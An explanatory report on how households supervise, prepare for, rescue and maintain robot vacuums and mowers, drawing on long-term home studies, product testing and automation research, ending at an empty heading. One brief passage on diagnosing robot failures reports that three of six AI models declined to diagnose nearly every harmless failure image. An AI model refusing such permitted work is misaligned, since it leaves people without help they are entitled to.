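# How ordinary owners oversee, work around and adapt to autonomous household machines

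## What do household machines do on their own, and what is left to the owner?

An autonomous household machine is a consumer device that carries out a task in the home without anyone steering it moment by moment. Robot vacuums are the most familiar kind, and others include robot mowers, learning thermostats and voice assistants. These machines still need owner oversight, which is everything a household does to start, limit, watch, correct or stop them. The people who provide it rarely have any training for it.

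In 2020, 11% of Danish households had a robot vacuum, and the number was constantly rising, according to a figure cited in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021). The Danish share is probably higher now, six years later, but a figure from one rich country is weak evidence about other countries. iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum, claimed to have sold 6 million of them between 2002 and 2010, according to *Lessons learned from robotic vacuum cleaners entering the home ecosystem* (Vaussard, Fink and colleagues, 2014).

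### A run and the work around it

A run is one cleaning or mowing session, from the start until the machine returns or fails. Preparation, also called pre-cleaning, is work that people do before a run so that it succeeds. In a flat with children, for example, somebody may pick socks, toys and charging cables off the floor and shut the door to the room where the robot always gets stuck. Somebody then presses the button or taps the app, unless the robot runs on a schedule. The robot cleans the floor and returns to its dock on its own unless something stops it. If it winds a shoelace round its brush, it stops and sends a message to a phone, and somebody has to go and free it. Freeing or restarting a machine that has got stuck or stopped is called a rescue. After the run somebody has to empty the dust bin, and every so often clean the brushes. Pets make the brushes harder to keep clean, and Consumer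 Reports, an American consumer organisation, found in its lab tests that hair gets stuck in the brushes of some models.

Schneiders and colleagues studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums, mops or mowers. Vacuuming or mowing had been one chore before the robot came. It then became three tasks, preparing, cleaning and maintaining, and the robot could do only the cleaning. One parent of three never started the vacuum while out of the house, for fear of having left something on the floor. In the children's rooms the robot would suck something up, stop and send a notification, "so the cleaning trip is wasted".

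All but one of the households also reported a drastic increase in vacuuming after getting a robot, in some cases to seven or more runs a week, and the preparation and upkeep increased with it. Owners still thought the robots were worth the work, and one described cleaning out a clogged robot as satisfying. But the researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, and more than half of the households ran more than one robot, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had lost patience with their robots.

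### From bumping to mapping

Early robot vacuums had no map. When the movable front bumper hit something, such as a chair leg, it pressed a switch, and the robot turned and drove on until it hit something else. Designers added a few fixed behaviours, such as following a wall or driving in a spiral, but the path was mostly random.

A robot that drives at random will cover a room, given time. Suppose, as an idealisation, that each stretch of driving falls on a random part of the floor. Once the robot has driven over an area equal to the whole room, about 37% of the floor is still untouched, because the robot has crossed many patches two or three times. The untouched share falls to about 14% after twice that distance and about 5% after three times, so an owner who stops the robot early gets a patchy floor. This happened in the Swiss study, which gave Roombas to nine households around Lausanne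 for six months in 2011. Vaussard and colleagues report some of its results. One mother ran the robot for five minutes in a spacious living room, carried it to another room, and then found that the living room was not fully clean. Eight of the nine households called the robot's path "stupid" and "not understandable", and six did not want to leave it to clean while they were out.

Later robots used mapping in place of the random walk. A robot with simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) builds a map from its sensor readings while working out its own position on that map. The sensor may be a camera that tracks features of the ceiling or a laser that measures the distance to the walls. With a map, the robot can drive in rows, record where it has been, and return to its dock when it has finished.

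Vaussard and colleagues compared the two approaches by running seven robots in a laboratory mock-up of a two-room apartment of 15.5 square metres and tracking them with an overhead camera. Even the slowest mapping robot finished, on average, three times faster than the random-walk models. The older random-walk method was slow but reached nearly everything, while two of the three ceiling-camera robots failed in half of their runs to get into a gap between a sofa, a wall and a bin. Mapping did not reliably prevent collisions either. The same two camera robots hit a weighted dustbin, fitted with an accelerometer to count impacts, about as often as the best of the random-walk robots. A map shows the robot where the walls are but does not warn it of loose objects such as socks.

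Robot vacuums can miss low objects partly because the laser on top of many models sits several inches above the floor and its beam passes over them, as Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* explains. The first model with a dedicated avoidance system that this testing site reviewed came out in 2020. Manufacturers have since added front-facing sensors nearer the ground: cameras with image-recognition software, infrared lasers, and projectors that cast a pattern of light and detect an object's shape from how the pattern bends. A robot also needs to recognize what it detects, so that it can keep well clear of dog mess but pass close to a shoe. If it kept that far from everything, it would leave large areas of floor dirty.

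The map also gave owners a new way to control the robot. On a phone, they can draw a no-go zone that the robot will not enter, which keeps it away from a tangle of cables without anyone having to pick them up. The new sensors have their own weaknesses, though. A laser can register a floor-length mirror as another room, and the infrared sensors that keep a robot from driving down the stairs can register a very dark floor as a drop.

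### How far the current models have got

Product testers now record when a robot vacuum needs human help. Lanctot's *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* describes the procedure that the testing site RTINGS was using in June 2025. A tester lays out shoes, socks, a USB cable, an extension cord, a steel pet bowl and fake pet waste, always in the same places, in a half-carpeted room. For each object, the tester records whether the robot avoided it and whether a person had to intervene. A request for help from the robot counts as an intervention, as does any contact with the fake waste. Otherwise, the tester lets a stuck robot try to free itself and steps in only if it clearly cannot detect that it is stuck. Each robot gets three runs and is scored on the worst.

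Obstacle-avoidance results for robot vacuums differ a great deal between models and between laboratories. The top robot in the Vacuum Wars ranking for autumn 2026 avoided all 24 objects on a standard course, and the next four each avoided 23. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*, a second-hand account of tests by the technology site CNET, reports much poorer results. Seven of the 24 models failed to avoid any of six obstacles, including one that its maker advertised as achieving "perfect obstacle avoidance". The best model avoided five but got simulated pet waste wrapped round its wheel. Part of the difference arises because the first figures cover the five best performers on one course, while the second cover a whole batch on another. A buyer who picks a robot without reading tests is choosing from something more like the whole batch.

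In the CNET tests, robots that picked up the most dirt tended to be worse at avoiding obstacles, though there were exceptions, including one model that did fairly well at both. A plausible explanation, from a researcher quoted by Techwalla, is that strong cleaning requires speed, suction and close contact with the floor, all of which leave less time to check for objects.

Even expensive robot vacuums can need supervision. The *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) covers a recent high-end model that CNET rated best for coverage. It avoided obstacles reasonably well on hard floors, but on carpet it frequently needed a person to step in, and the reviewers would not leave it unsupervised in a home with accident-prone pets. Cheaper machines can fail in more basic ways. *Robot vacuum cleaners to avoid buying*, from the Australian consumer group CHOICE, describes one that got caught in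 the tassels of a rug, freed itself, and drove straight back into them.

Owners still have to prepare the floor, though less than before. Consumer Reports' *2 Best Robot Vacuums of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed* tells readers to move clothes and toys off the floor before a run. Even after awarding a perfect score, Vacuum Wars advises owners to remove dangerous items and clean up pet accidents first. A few recent robots have an arm for moving small objects, but with most, owners still have to pick up things like socks themselves.

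The owner's maintenance work has changed more than it has shrunk. A self-emptying dock sucks the dirt out of the robot after a run, and the one on Vacuum Wars' top-ranked model holds up to 68 days of debris. Many docks also wash and dry the mop. The owner still has to empty the dock and wipe the robot's extra sensors. Vacuum Wars found several owners of one advanced model who said it navigated better after they cleaned its sensors. On cheaper mopping robots, the owner still does almost all of the work. CHOICE tested one that needed someone to mark every carpet in the app or put up a physical barrier to keep it from mopping the rugs. The owner also had to prepare the pad and water tank by hand and wash the pads afterwards.

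### Mowers, thermostats, routines and voices

Virant's *Best robot lawn mowers 2026*, written for the British consumer group Which?, distinguishes robot mowers that stay inside a boundary wire from newer ones that navigate by satellite, camera or laser. The owner or an installer pegs the wire round the lawn, and most wired mowers cut in a random pattern. Among the newer mowers, satellite guidance can drop out under heavy trees, cameras need a clear edge to the grass, and a laser can mistake tall weeds for a permanent obstacle. Virant suggests that owners may not have to deal with the mower again after setting it up if nothing goes wrong, but also reports that some models get stuck and need lifting free.

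A learning thermostat builds a heating schedule from the settings people choose and, on some models, from when they are at home. An automated routine links a trigger to an action, such as turning on a light when a motion sensor detects someone. Voice assistants such as Alexa or Google Assistant act on spoken requests, and in many homes they can also start a robot vacuum. Mistakes by these systems are harder to spot than a vacuum's because they don't get physically stuck.

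### The owner as supervisor

Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine does a task and a person looks after the machine. The standard account comes from the American engineer Thomas Sheridan. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior. Report of a Workshop*, define it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. The person acts like a manager with staff, giving general directions that the automation turns into detailed actions and getting back a summary of what happened. A digest of Sheridan's 2021 version, *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, lists five roles in chronological order: planning, teaching (instructing the machine), monitoring, intervening and learning. Looking after a robot vacuum involves all five.

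| Role | With a robot vacuum | What the owner has to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Decide which rooms to clean, how often, and whether someone should be home | Memory of earlier runs |
| Instruct | Press start, set a schedule, draw a no-go zone | The app and the manual |
| Monitor | Listen from the next room, check the phone, look at the floor afterwards | Noise, notifications, visible dirt |
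| Intervene | Stop the robot, carry it to another room, rescue it | Whatever is visibly wrong |
| Learn | Notice that the same cable stops it every week, and deal with the cable | Whatever the household remembers |

As owners learn from repeated runs, they start to alter the home. Someone who tires of lifting the same cable before every run may clip it to the wall. A lasting change like this, made to a home or garden for the sake of the machine, is a home adaptation. Unlike preparation, which must be repeated before each run, an adaptation keeps working even after everyone has forgotten about it.

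Masking means preventing or repairing a machine's failures in a way that makes it look more capable than it is. One person in the Danish study had a robot that could drive into the bathroom but not get out, so they closed the bathroom door before each run. The robot then had no failures in the bathroom, though it was no better at getting out of one. Owners can mask failures without intending to deceive anyone, because they only want a clean floor.

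Sheridan's five roles apply to trained operators as well as owners, but an operator at a chemical plant, for example, gets far more help with them. Written procedures explain what each alarm means and how to respond. Owners rely on trial and household habit, which can defeat the machine's purpose. Most of the Swiss households switched the robot off and unplugged its dock between runs to save electricity. This is sensible with an ordinary appliance, but it prevents the robot from starting scheduled runs.

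The operator also has instruments that measure the process. Roombas of the Swiss study's generation offered a few lights and sounds. A current app can show a map of where the robot went, which is an improvement, but the map doesn't measure the dirt. When Vaussard and colleagues spread flour, sand and wood shavings on test floors, most of their robots collected about 90% from smooth concrete, and all collected less than 35% from short-pile carpet. Carpet is still hard to clean. The best result on medium-pile carpet in CNET's recent tests, as Techwalla reports it, was 47.54% of the sand. A map of that run could show that the robot covered the whole carpet, even though more than half the sand was still there.

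Finally, an operator's job is to watch for the length of a shift, and then somebody else takes over. A robot vacuum may run while its owner is at work, asleep or cooking, and no one has the task of watching it. When the Roombas first arrived, members of all nine Swiss households followed them out of curiosity and tried to work out how they chose their path, but nothing obliged them to keep doing so.

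## How does an owner's attention change over the first six months?

New owners tend to watch a robot vacuum closely and try it out for the first few weeks, the novelty period, and then mostly leave it alone. The fullest account of how this period ends comes from the Atlanta study, in which Georgia Tech researchers gave Roombas to 30 households and kept visiting them for six months. *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009) describes the study, which ran from June 2007 to August 2008.

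None of the households had owned a domestic robot before, unlike the 30 enthusiasts Sung's group had interviewed through an online forum in 2007. The 48 participants, 22 men and 26 women, had an average age of 42. Fifteen of the households had children, 16 had pets, and seven paid for a cleaning service. The researchers turned away anyone who planned to move within six months, because room layout affects how people use the robot.

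### Five visits to each home

The researchers planned five visits to each household. They made 149 of the 150, because one household dropped out after the fourth.

| Visit | When | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A week before delivery | Asked about cleaning habits and expectations of robots; had the household draw a floor plan and mark where the robot would run |
| 2 | Delivery | Watched the household unpack and start the robot, without giving advice; collected ratings before and after the first run |
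| 3 | Two weeks later | Asked about use; had people mark the floor plan again, repeat the ratings and fill in an activity card |
| 4 | Two months after delivery | Repeated the questions and exercises of the third visit |
| 5 | Six months after delivery | Repeated them again; added a maintenance checklist, questions about the robot's sounds, and a comparison with other appliances |

The floor plan let the researchers compare what people intended with what they did. One household expected the Roomba to take over most of its vacuuming, but by the last visit, their marked-up plan showed that they were using it only to clean particular spots.

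Participants rated the robot on seven-point scales for qualities such as intelligence, usefulness and entertainment value. The activity card listed 11 things people were known to do with a Roomba, including cleaning with it, naming it, dressing it up, modifying it and watching it for fun. Participants ticked the ones they had done.

### What faded and what settled

At two weeks, most households ticked "watch it for fun" on a list of 11 activities, but hardly any did at six months. One household ticked 10 of the activities at two weeks and none at the end, not even cleaning. Children who had been excited to switch the robot on at two weeks had stopped doing so by two months.

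The card's question was about watching for entertainment, so the answers don't directly show that people stopped checking the robot's work. People who no longer find the robot amusing may still look at the floor afterwards. But people who watch for fun also happen to see the robot miss a corner or suck up a cable, and a household that stops watching no longer sees these problems by chance.

Use of the robot settled at about two months. How often people ran it, and who ran it, changed less between two and six months than between two weeks and two months. However, one household was still trying out the remote control and the scheduling function at two months. Another left the robot unused for four months and began to run it regularly in the fifth, after taking it to a holiday cottage.

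The two-month figure is approximate. The researchers made no visits between two weeks and two months, so use could have settled in the third week or the seventh. They had also chosen the two-month mark in advance, because an earlier study of a robot in a school suggested that routines would have formed by then.

After two months, the main change was that people reported more technical problems and dealt with them differently. The paper doesn't give counts, and the increase could come from the longer gap between visits. The last two visits were about four months apart, while the two before them were about six weeks apart, so even at a constant fault rate people would have had nearly three times as many faults to report at the last visit. A real increase in the fault rate is still plausible, because brushes clog, batteries age, and a household that has lost interest may clean the robot less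 often. That would be bad for owner oversight, since faults would become more common after the household had stopped watching.

### "Preprogrammed to fail"

One participant was among the keenest at the start. The day after delivery she emailed the researchers to say she had renamed her Roomba from Andreas to Ricky, and later she sent them news articles about robots. When Ricky broke down, she asked them for help. The researchers wanted to know how households coped with trouble, so they asked her to try to fix it herself first. She replied angrily that she had just realised they had given every participant a Roomba "preprogrammed to fail". She wrote that she was disabled and busy, and did not know where the manual was. The researchers explained themselves again and offered help.

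Her suspicion was wrong but reasonable. A Roomba of that period gave its owner little information when it failed, and she knew that the people who had supplied hers were studying her reactions. Her early interest in the robot had not taught her how to repair it. Unlike an ordinary buyer, she could ask the researchers for help.

Another household's attention returned when its robot broke. In *Pimp My Roomba*, a paper on the same 30 homes, Sung, Grinter and Christensen report that one family's Roomba got wet and stopped working in the fifth month. Both adults worked hard to repair it, and were so pleased when it worked again that they bought it a decorative cover as a reward. The robot was no longer new by then, so a household that gives its robot little everyday attention may still care whether it works.

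### Why routine use is hard to study

The researchers first asked participants to keep a log with a disposable camera or a scrapbook. After four households, only one person had recorded anything, and that was in their own diary. The others forgot, or found it hard to remember to fetch a camera every time they cleaned. The researchers then replaced the logs with a request to email them if anything unusual happened, and seven participants did. This worked better, but it favours memorable events over ordinary runs that leave some dirt behind the sofa.

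Interviews became less useful as the months passed. By the two-month visit, participants had trouble describing what they did with the robot. One said the robot had become such a natural part of the household that she kept track of it no more than she did her refrigerator or microwave. The researchers acknowledge that the longer gap between visits may also have made it harder for participants to remember what they had done.

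Guilt also distorted the answers. One household had run its Roomba only a couple of times in two months. When the researchers asked why, the family said they had judged it unfairly and should have used it more. People who rarely used the robot tended to say they had used it, without giving any detail. So at the last visit the researchers asked when the robot made a sound, a question that is difficult to bluff. Most users could describe the sounds for starting, stopping and a low battery, while some people did not know it made any. Interviewing household members together also helped, since they could correct one another.

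A recording device inside the robot would have avoided some of these problems. The researchers decided against one because they wanted people to live with an unmodified product. Participants later said they would have found logging invasive. After the dispute over Ricky, the researchers were relieved that they had not tampered with the robots.

The Swiss study, which copied much of the Atlanta design, had more success with diaries. In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) asked households to record their cleaning for a period before the two-week visit and for ten days before each of the last two visits. The diaries captured 634 cleaning tasks, 193 of them involving the robot. A diary may be easier to keep for a short, fixed period than indefinitely. The diaries also showed that people tended to stop the robot by hand before it had finished, which they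 might not have thought to mention. As a result, a third of its timed runs lasted 15 minutes or less. But keeping a diary can make people clean more, and the Swiss researchers suspected that this had happened early in their study.

### Four stages of adoption

Sung's group used the Atlanta results to build a model called the Domestic Robot Ecology, which traces the robot's relationships with the people, rooms and housework in a home through four stages. Fink and colleagues describe these stages and illustrate them with households from their own study.

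1. **Pre-adoption.** People form expectations before the robot arrives. One Swiss girl of eight had expected a robot with arms and a head. When she saw a Roomba, she folded her arms and went up to her room.
2. **Adoption.** People watch the robot and test it. The Swiss participants let it bump into their feet, picked it up while it was moving, and in some cases put it on a table to see whether it would drive off the edge.
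3. **Adaptation.** People learn what the robot can and cannot do, and change their habits or their home to suit it. One man kept coming home to find his robot stuck. He dealt with each cause in turn, and after a week he could leave it to run.
4. **Use and retention.** The robot becomes part of the routine. People maintain it, but they no longer show it to guests or make changes for it. The Swiss households that reached this stage did so after about two months.

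Most of the watching happens in the second and third stages. By the fourth, people spoke of the Roomba as "just another cleaning tool".

The Swiss ratings show opinions cooling over the same months. The robot's average score for usefulness fell from 5.2 out of seven just after the first run to 4.2 at six months, and its score for impact on the household fell from 4.2 to 2.8. People had come to expect less of the robot but did not find it harder to use, as its score for ease of use was 6.1 both times. These averages come from only 15 people, who filled in their ratings in front of their families. The researchers threw out the emotional attachment scores because the two interviewers had explained the term differently.

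The Swiss study is weaker support for the model than it may seem. Its researchers had planned to develop their own model, but found that their results mostly fitted the existing one and sorted them under its headings. They visited at two weeks, two months and six months, so they could not date the end of the novelty period any more precisely than the Atlanta team had. Not every household went through the stages in order. Some seemed to make up their minds after the first run, others were still undecided at six months, and only three of the nine adopted the robot for good. The model is useful for describing what happened in a home, but not for predicting how long a stage will last or who will drop out.

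### Newer and longer studies

Much of the newer evidence concerns social robots, which talk, teach or play. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) reports that, in earlier research on home robots, people interacted with them less after a few weeks and often stopped altogether within six months. In a home trial, *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) found that families generally used the robot less as the novelty wore off, but kept up the main activities better than extras such as jokes and dances. Similarly, in the Atlanta households, watching for fun nearly vanished while the amount of cleaning held fairly steady.

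In the longest follow-up, *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) went back to 19 of 20 Toronto-area families who had bought Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud, and had taken part in a six-month study in 2021. Eighteen still had the robot. Use had dropped sharply after the first year and then levelled off at a low rate, although many families still cared about the robot. When one family let the battery run flat, their nine-year-old cried that they had killed it, and the family kept it charged after that. Counting only how many families still had the robot would therefore badly overstate how much they used it. The follow-up had no automatic logs, so the usage trend relies on families' memories of four years.

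Use does not always fade. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) followed autistic children whose families already had a consumer robot at home. Of the 19 families who kept using it during the study, 16 reported daily or almost daily use. The novelty had probably worn off for these families before the study began, and families that had already given up on the robot would have had little reason to join.

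Low use can also have causes other than boredom. *Co-STAR* (2026) put a robot that runs mental exercises into the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. They completed 31 sessions in total, and when people completed fewer than expected, the reason was often a technical fault rather than a lack of motivation, a difference that a usage log alone would not show.

For *Beyond Vacuuming*, Shiokawa, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 robot vacuum owners. Forty per cent said they ran the robot every day, and the average clean took an hour and 47 minutes. Watching a daily run of that length from start to finish would take more than 12 hours a week. Most of these owners worked from home at least some of the time, so many may have been within earshot, but the survey did not measure how much attention they paid. It also probably missed people who had stopped using their robot.

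### How far to trust the findings

Both six-month studies relied on volunteers with free robots. iRobot donated the Atlanta Roombas and supported the Swiss study. The Swiss team avoided households with no interest in having a robot. In Atlanta, 46 of the 48 participants had a college or graduate degree, and the researchers classed 19 as technical because of their training, work or hobbies. Participants kept their Roombas afterwards, so they never had to decide whether the machine was worth its price. A paying customer has more reason to persist with a disappointing robot, or to return it.

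The research also encouraged people to pay attention. Atlanta participants drew, rated and discussed their robots during repeated visits. Sung and colleagues gave 15 of the 30 households a kit of stickers, letters and vouchers for customising the Roomba. Six of them customised it, and all six said that this made them feel more connected to the robot. None of the households without a kit customised theirs. If people lost interest in watching despite this encouragement, owners who aren't being studied probably lose interest at least as quickly.

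It is harder to say how much people really used their robots. When the Atlanta researchers asked, nobody said they had felt obliged to run the Roomba for the study. But some had shown guilt about not using it, and people who feel guilty are likely to overstate their use. One remedy is to combine a robot's own records with interviews, as *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (2022) did with older adults who had a social robot at home for one to 12 months.

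Six months is long for a study in this field. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 studies and counted a study as long-term if the same people used a robot for more than three sessions across three days. A study can meet that standard and still end well before the novelty wears off.

### What probably holds for better robots

Attention will probably fall with newer robots too, as it did with the early Roombas, since the same decline has appeared with quite different machines. Better robots may speed it up. People followed the early models partly to work out how they chose their path, which is easier to understand when a robot drives in neat rows. Better robots also get stuck less often, so owners have fewer reasons to look at them. Owners will still find routine use hard to recall because they pay little attention to it. An app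 that keeps a history of runs could give researchers some of what owners forget, but it would not show whether anyone had been watching.

The two-month figure is less reliable because it depends on when the researchers visited and on a robot that took more getting used to than a current one. The particular robot faults of 2007 also matter less now.

Parts will still wear out, although perhaps on a slower timetable. Ecovacs' *How Long Do Robot Vacuums Last?*, a manufacturer's guide, tells owners to expect routine upkeep and the occasional new brush or filter in the first two years, and often a new battery in the second or third. On that timetable, a six-month study would end before the battery began to fade, and most households would have stopped watching the robot long before.

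## What do owners watch for, and when do they step in?

Most owners stop watching a robot vacuum for fun within a few months, but many keep checking it for years, usually to see whether it is cleaning as it should or has got stuck. The Danish study by Schneiders and colleagues looked closely at how owners check.

### How the Danish researchers worked

The researchers spoke to 27 people in 24 households. They interviewed 12 households by phone or online, partly because of the pandemic. They visited another nine, where owners showed them around the home, demonstrated their robots and apps, pointed out trouble spots and explained how they dealt with them. The last three households had never owned a domestic robot. Each got a Roborock vacuum and mop with a live camera for ten days, and a notebook for a diary. The researchers visited them on the first day, about halfway through and at the end.

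The study included complete beginners and people who had owned robots for up to ten years. But it followed nobody for more than ten days, so most of the evidence is what owners said about themselves in one conversation. Twenty-two of the 27 participants were men, and in 21 households the researchers interviewed only the person mainly responsible for the robot. That person probably checks it more than anyone else in the family, so the study may make households look more watchful than they are.

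### Four checking habits

Owners in the Danish and Swiss studies kept track of their robots by watching them in person, running them only while at home, checking them remotely, or waiting for an alert.

Watching in person shows the most, but few people keep it up. During the first run in the Swiss homes, some people told the robot to go back for crumbs it had missed. Listening takes less effort. One 71-year-old woman in the Swiss study liked her Roomba's noise because it gave her the impression that the robot was "actually working", but most other participants found the noise annoying. Most of the Danish participants did not want to see or hear their robots, and they timed runs to avoid being there. When the pandemic kept people at home, several said they ran the robot less or found it more annoying.

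Some owners don't watch the robot but want to be nearby while it runs. A Danish parent of three always waited until getting home to start the vacuum, for fear of clutter on the floor. An alert that the robot has swallowed a sock is little use to an owner who is at work. Three households new to robots also avoided starting them remotely.

Schneiders and colleagues attribute much of this caution to under-trust, or trusting a machine less than its abilities deserve. They saw it in some experienced owners too. The label doesn't fit the parent of three very well. With children aged six, three and under one, the parent had good reason to doubt the state of the floor, however good the robot was. Trusting the robot more would probably have led to more wasted runs.

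Most of the Danish households also checked or controlled their robots remotely. All of them used an official app, which on many models can show the robot's progress on a map. One owner started the vacuum when leaving work so that it would finish before they got home. A remote start can fail if nobody has prepared the floor. One household had left cables and a bag under a desk, and the robot sent an error message and failed to clean.

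One family bought a cheap robot mower with no internet connection because their lawn was small and flat, about 12 by 8 metres. They then installed smart cameras pointing at the lawn so they could watch the mower remotely. Another owner chose a vacuum because its app would show what it was doing while nobody was home. "I'm not quite sure what I can use this for," the owner said, but still found it very interesting to observe.

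That person had owned a robot vacuum for four years. Schneiders and colleagues found the same interest in other long-standing owners and concluded that it was not a novelty effect. In the Atlanta and Swiss studies, attention faded within months, but the Roombas in those studies had no app, so owners had to go and look at them or listen for them. Checking a phone takes a few seconds, which makes the habit easier to keep. The Danish study also didn't count how often people looked, so some owners who said they monitored their robots may have done so rarely.

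Waiting for an alert takes the least effort. The owner ignores the robot until a phone alert that it is stuck or needs maintenance. This suits people like the Danish participant who said of the robot, "I absolutely don't want to see it." However, the robot can only send alerts about faults it detects, and they often arrive after the run has failed. Schneiders and colleagues suggested that robots could instead notify people before a planned run, in time to clear the floor or lawn. Such a warning might have saved a towel that one participant left on the grass. The mower destroyed it, then broke down and needed help.

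### Stepping in too soon or too late

Owners can also interfere too much. The Swiss households often stopped the robot by hand, which is why a third of the 141 timed runs lasted 15 minutes or less.

Most participants wanted to use the Roomba like their ordinary vacuum cleaner. They expected it to clean room by room, pass over each spot once, and do a better job in less time. When they vacuumed by hand, they usually took 20 to 30 minutes. But if an owner stops a robot that moves randomly after so little time, the floor will be patchy, and the owner may decide that the robot cleans badly when the real cause was stopping it early.

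Fink and colleagues concluded that the robot worked best when people let it work without intervening much. Owners needed several attempts to learn this. Three of the nine households seemed to find a good way of using the robot, although one of them stopped using it anyway. The other six were unwilling to put in the effort and gave up experimenting after some disappointment.

Some of the short runs were probably sensible, since people used the robot most in the kitchen, where a few minutes may be enough to pick up crumbs after a meal. The published figures do not separate these quick jobs from runs that people cut short out of impatience. Still, a third is a large share for a machine designed to finish by itself.

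People also interfered out of kindness. Children in the Swiss study gathered crumbs and put them in the robot's path. The 71-year-old woman started collecting dust herself while her Roomba was running because she felt bad about letting it work alone, which did no harm but didn't save her any work.

Current mapping robots clean in rows, so stopping early leaves one part of the home untouched instead of scattered patches, and the owner can more easily see that the job is unfinished. Owners may also be less tempted to interrupt, because the path makes more sense to someone watching it.

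Owners can also step in too late. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a home trial of a robot that reminded families about their routines. Four families lost time with the robot because it failed to dock properly and its battery ran out before anyone noticed. Someone who checked the dock could have fixed the problem in a moment.

### What goes wrong most often

Customer reviews cover far more households than any field study. In *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures*, Honig and colleagues (2022) classified 10,072 Amazon reviews of small household robots, mostly posted before obstacle avoidance became common. They sorted the failures customers described into 12 types, grouped as technical, interaction or service failures, and compared the failures with the star ratings.

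Two technical problems were both common and especially damaging to ratings: failure to complete the task and a lack of robustness, as when a robot breaks or wears out. Technical failures in general hurt ratings more than problems with using the robot or dealing with the company. Some reviewers complained that their robot needed too much supervision, and some had taped over its sensors. Tape can stop a robot from mistaking a dark carpet for a drop, but it may also keep the robot from detecting a real staircase.

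Reviews are a poor guide to how often robots fail. People may be more likely to write a review when they are delighted or furious, and they cannot report dirt they haven't noticed. Many probably write soon after buying, before parts have had time to wear out, so the number of complaints about robustness is striking.

The star ratings also don't show who kept using the robot. A customer may give two stars and keep using it, or give five stars and stop a year later. The closest evidence on continued use comes from *Users taking the blame?*, a study of service robots. It found that failures sharply reduced users' willingness to stay with a service, and that users blamed the company rather than the robot. These findings may carry over to household appliances, but someone who has already paid for a robot vacuum has a reason to keep using it that a service customer lacks.

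Manufacturers tend to blame failures on conditions in the home. In Ideal Home's *why your robot vacuum cleaner keeps getting stuck*, a robotics engineer at Dyson, which sells robot vacuums, lists loose cables, low lighting and clutter as common causes. The advice is practical, and the testers' results support it on cables. But every home has cables and most have clutter, so the advice also shifts responsibility from the product to the owner.

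### How owners find and fix the fault

When a robot fails, its owner usually starts from a symptom. The repair site iFixit organises its help pages for robot vacuums by symptom.

| What the owner notices | Usual cause |
| --- | --- |
| The robot gets lost or bumps into walls | Dirty sensors or a navigation error |
| It drives around but picks up little dirt | A blockage or a dirty filter |
| It skips part of the home | Navigation, mapping or a blocked area |
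| It flashes lights or shows an error | Whatever the code indicates, which is usually clear |

Owners can fix most of these faults without special skill. According to iFixit's *when your little helper needs help*, a thorough cleaning or a small replacement part is often enough. iFixit also encourages owners to post photos and notes about their own repairs. It sells parts and wants people to repair things, so it has a reason to be optimistic about repairs. Still, the list suggests that many owners who think their robot is defective only need to clean it. The list also helps only people who notice a symptom and look for the cause.

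Some causes of failure are hard to see from outside. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) examined how a robot should decide whether to act on its own diagnosis of a failure or interrupt a person to ask. The decision depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be right. If a robot cannot find the object it was sent to fetch, images can reveal the problem. If it fails to grasp the object, images show little of the cause, though the robot's own sensors may have recorded it.

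The study gave images of failures to six open AI models. Three declined to diagnose nearly every failure, and the other three named a cause nearly every time. None did better than always guessing the most common cause. The researchers did not test whether people would do better, but an owner faces a similar problem. A vacuum stopped in the middle of the floor may look the same whether it has a jammed wheel or a failing battery, so an error message that names the wheel saves a lot of guessing.

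*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that whoever detects an error may be unable to fix it, which makes good messages more important. A robot vacuum can detect a jammed brush but cannot pull out the shoelace jamming it. An owner can see dust on the carpet but may not know why the robot left it there.

People are generally willing to help when a robot tells them how. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), all 38 participants helped a robot through repeated failures, although one pair did so only after an experimenter explained that they should follow its instructions. When an unplanned fault occurred, participants tried the instructions they had learned from earlier faults. Owners probably do the same at home, first trying a restart if that worked last time. While helping, participants also repeatedly pressed the robot's bumper by accident, which briefly locked its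 motors.

People lose patience when a robot keeps making errors. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) found that people reacted to nearly 98% of robot errors outside the laboratory. In the 13 interactions where the robot made more than one error, people physically stepped in to help in nine and disengaged in six, for example by looking at their phones or walking away. They did both in at least two. These are small numbers, and the participants were standing near the robot. An owner who is out of the house will not react to an error unless the robot sends a message.

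### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains how automation can leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. Designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but they still leave people the tasks they can't think how to automate. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

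Operators must typically monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Yet the operator takes over when something is wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of this, but a person responding to a sudden failure has no time to do so.

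Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean.

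Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. The Danish owner who liked following the vacuum on an app, without knowing what use that was, is a mild domestic example.

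### How far the argument fits a home

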